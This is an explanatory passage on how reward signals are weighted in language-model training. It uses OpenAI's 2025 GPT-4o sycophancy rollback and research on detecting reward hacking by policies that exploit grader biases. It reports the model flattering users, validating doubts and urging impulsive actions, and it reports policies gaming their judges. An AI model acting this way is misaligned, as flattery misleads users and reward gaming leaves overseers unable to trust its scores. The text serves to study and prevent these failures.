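A similar problem affected ChatGPT users when OpenAI updated its GPT-4o model on 24 and 25 April 2025. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing it on 28 April.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2 May 2025) says that the company trains its models on several reward signals, whose "relative weighting" shapes the resulting behaviour. The update it examines added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers, and changed how the model used memory and recent data. In OpenAI's early assessment, each change had looked beneficial individually, but together they had "weakened the influence of our primary reward signal", which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI also said that user feedback can favour agreeable answers and had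 probably amplified the shift.

The company did not name the primary signal, publish any weights or explain how it combines the signals, and it did not blame the ratings alone. But if the signals form a weighted sum, adding a new one can weaken an existing one. Suppose an honest answer scores 0.8 on the primary signal and a flattering one 0.6, while users' ratings give them 0.5 and 0.9. With only the primary signal, at a weight of 1, the honest answer leads by 0.2. If the ratings are added with a weight above 0.5, the flattering answer wins, even though the primary signal's weight is still 1.

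OpenAI's tests before the launch did not stop the update. The model did well on the standard evaluations, but none of the ones used to approve launches measured sycophancy. A small number of users tried the model and seemed to like it, but that trial relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so it shared a bias with the new reward signal. OpenAI launched the update even though some expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off.

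For GPT-5, OpenAI scored responses for sycophancy and used the score as a reward signal in training, according to a passage from its *GPT-5 System Card* quoted in the blog post *GPT-5s Are Alive*.

### Checks on fitted weights

Before training, a designer can test the weights on comparisons held out from the fit. If the weights are supposed to represent people's preferences, people should make those comparisons. She can also refit the weights with a different grader and distrust any weight that changes sign, as the readability weight did for Go and colleagues.

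It also helps to turn the weights into a choice that anyone can judge. For driving rewards, Knox and colleagues calculate how often a car could crash before the reward favoured leaving it parked. Suppose a successful trip scores 10, a trip that ends in a crash halfway scores −10, and staying parked scores −5. If a share $p$ of trips succeed, driving and parking tie when

$$10p - 10(1 - p) = -5,$$

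which gives $p = 0.25$. This reward prefers driving even if nearly three trips in four end in a crash. Three numbers that look reasonable on a page become absurd when somebody states the choice they imply.

During training, the designer should report the average reward profile beside the total, since the total can rise while accuracy falls. She also needs a second judge to check the scores. In *Rubric Dropout*, a stronger judge regrades the policy's answers to unfamiliar questions every 20 training steps, and the researchers track the share of items that only the training judge marks as met. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) give a grader known biases, so that one can test whether a monitoring method detects when the policy starts to exploit them.

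The designer can check whether a weight has the effect its label suggests by training several policies that differ only in that weight. She should also measure behaviour that the reward does not cover. Lamparth and colleagues found that their length penalty made a model less accurate on open-ended questions but did not change its score on a multiple-choice test, so that test alone would not have revealed the damage.

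They also prove that no score computed on a fixed set of responses can reliably distinguish a successful correction from one that has moved the problem elsewhere or gone too far. This holds even if the true reward of every response is known, because the outcome also depends on the model that training starts from. They recommend testing the responses that trained policies write, starting from at least two different models, and tracking length, confidence and sycophancy. None of the 30 published corrections they reviewed came with enough evidence to show it had worked.

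Changing one weight at a time can miss interactions, as OpenAI found when it combined changes to GPT-4o that had each looked beneficial. The final combination therefore needs its own test, in which people compare whole responses without seeing the rubric or the scores. The developer also has to be willing to act on their judgment. OpenAI has since committed to blocking launches over concerns of this kind, even when its trials with users look good.
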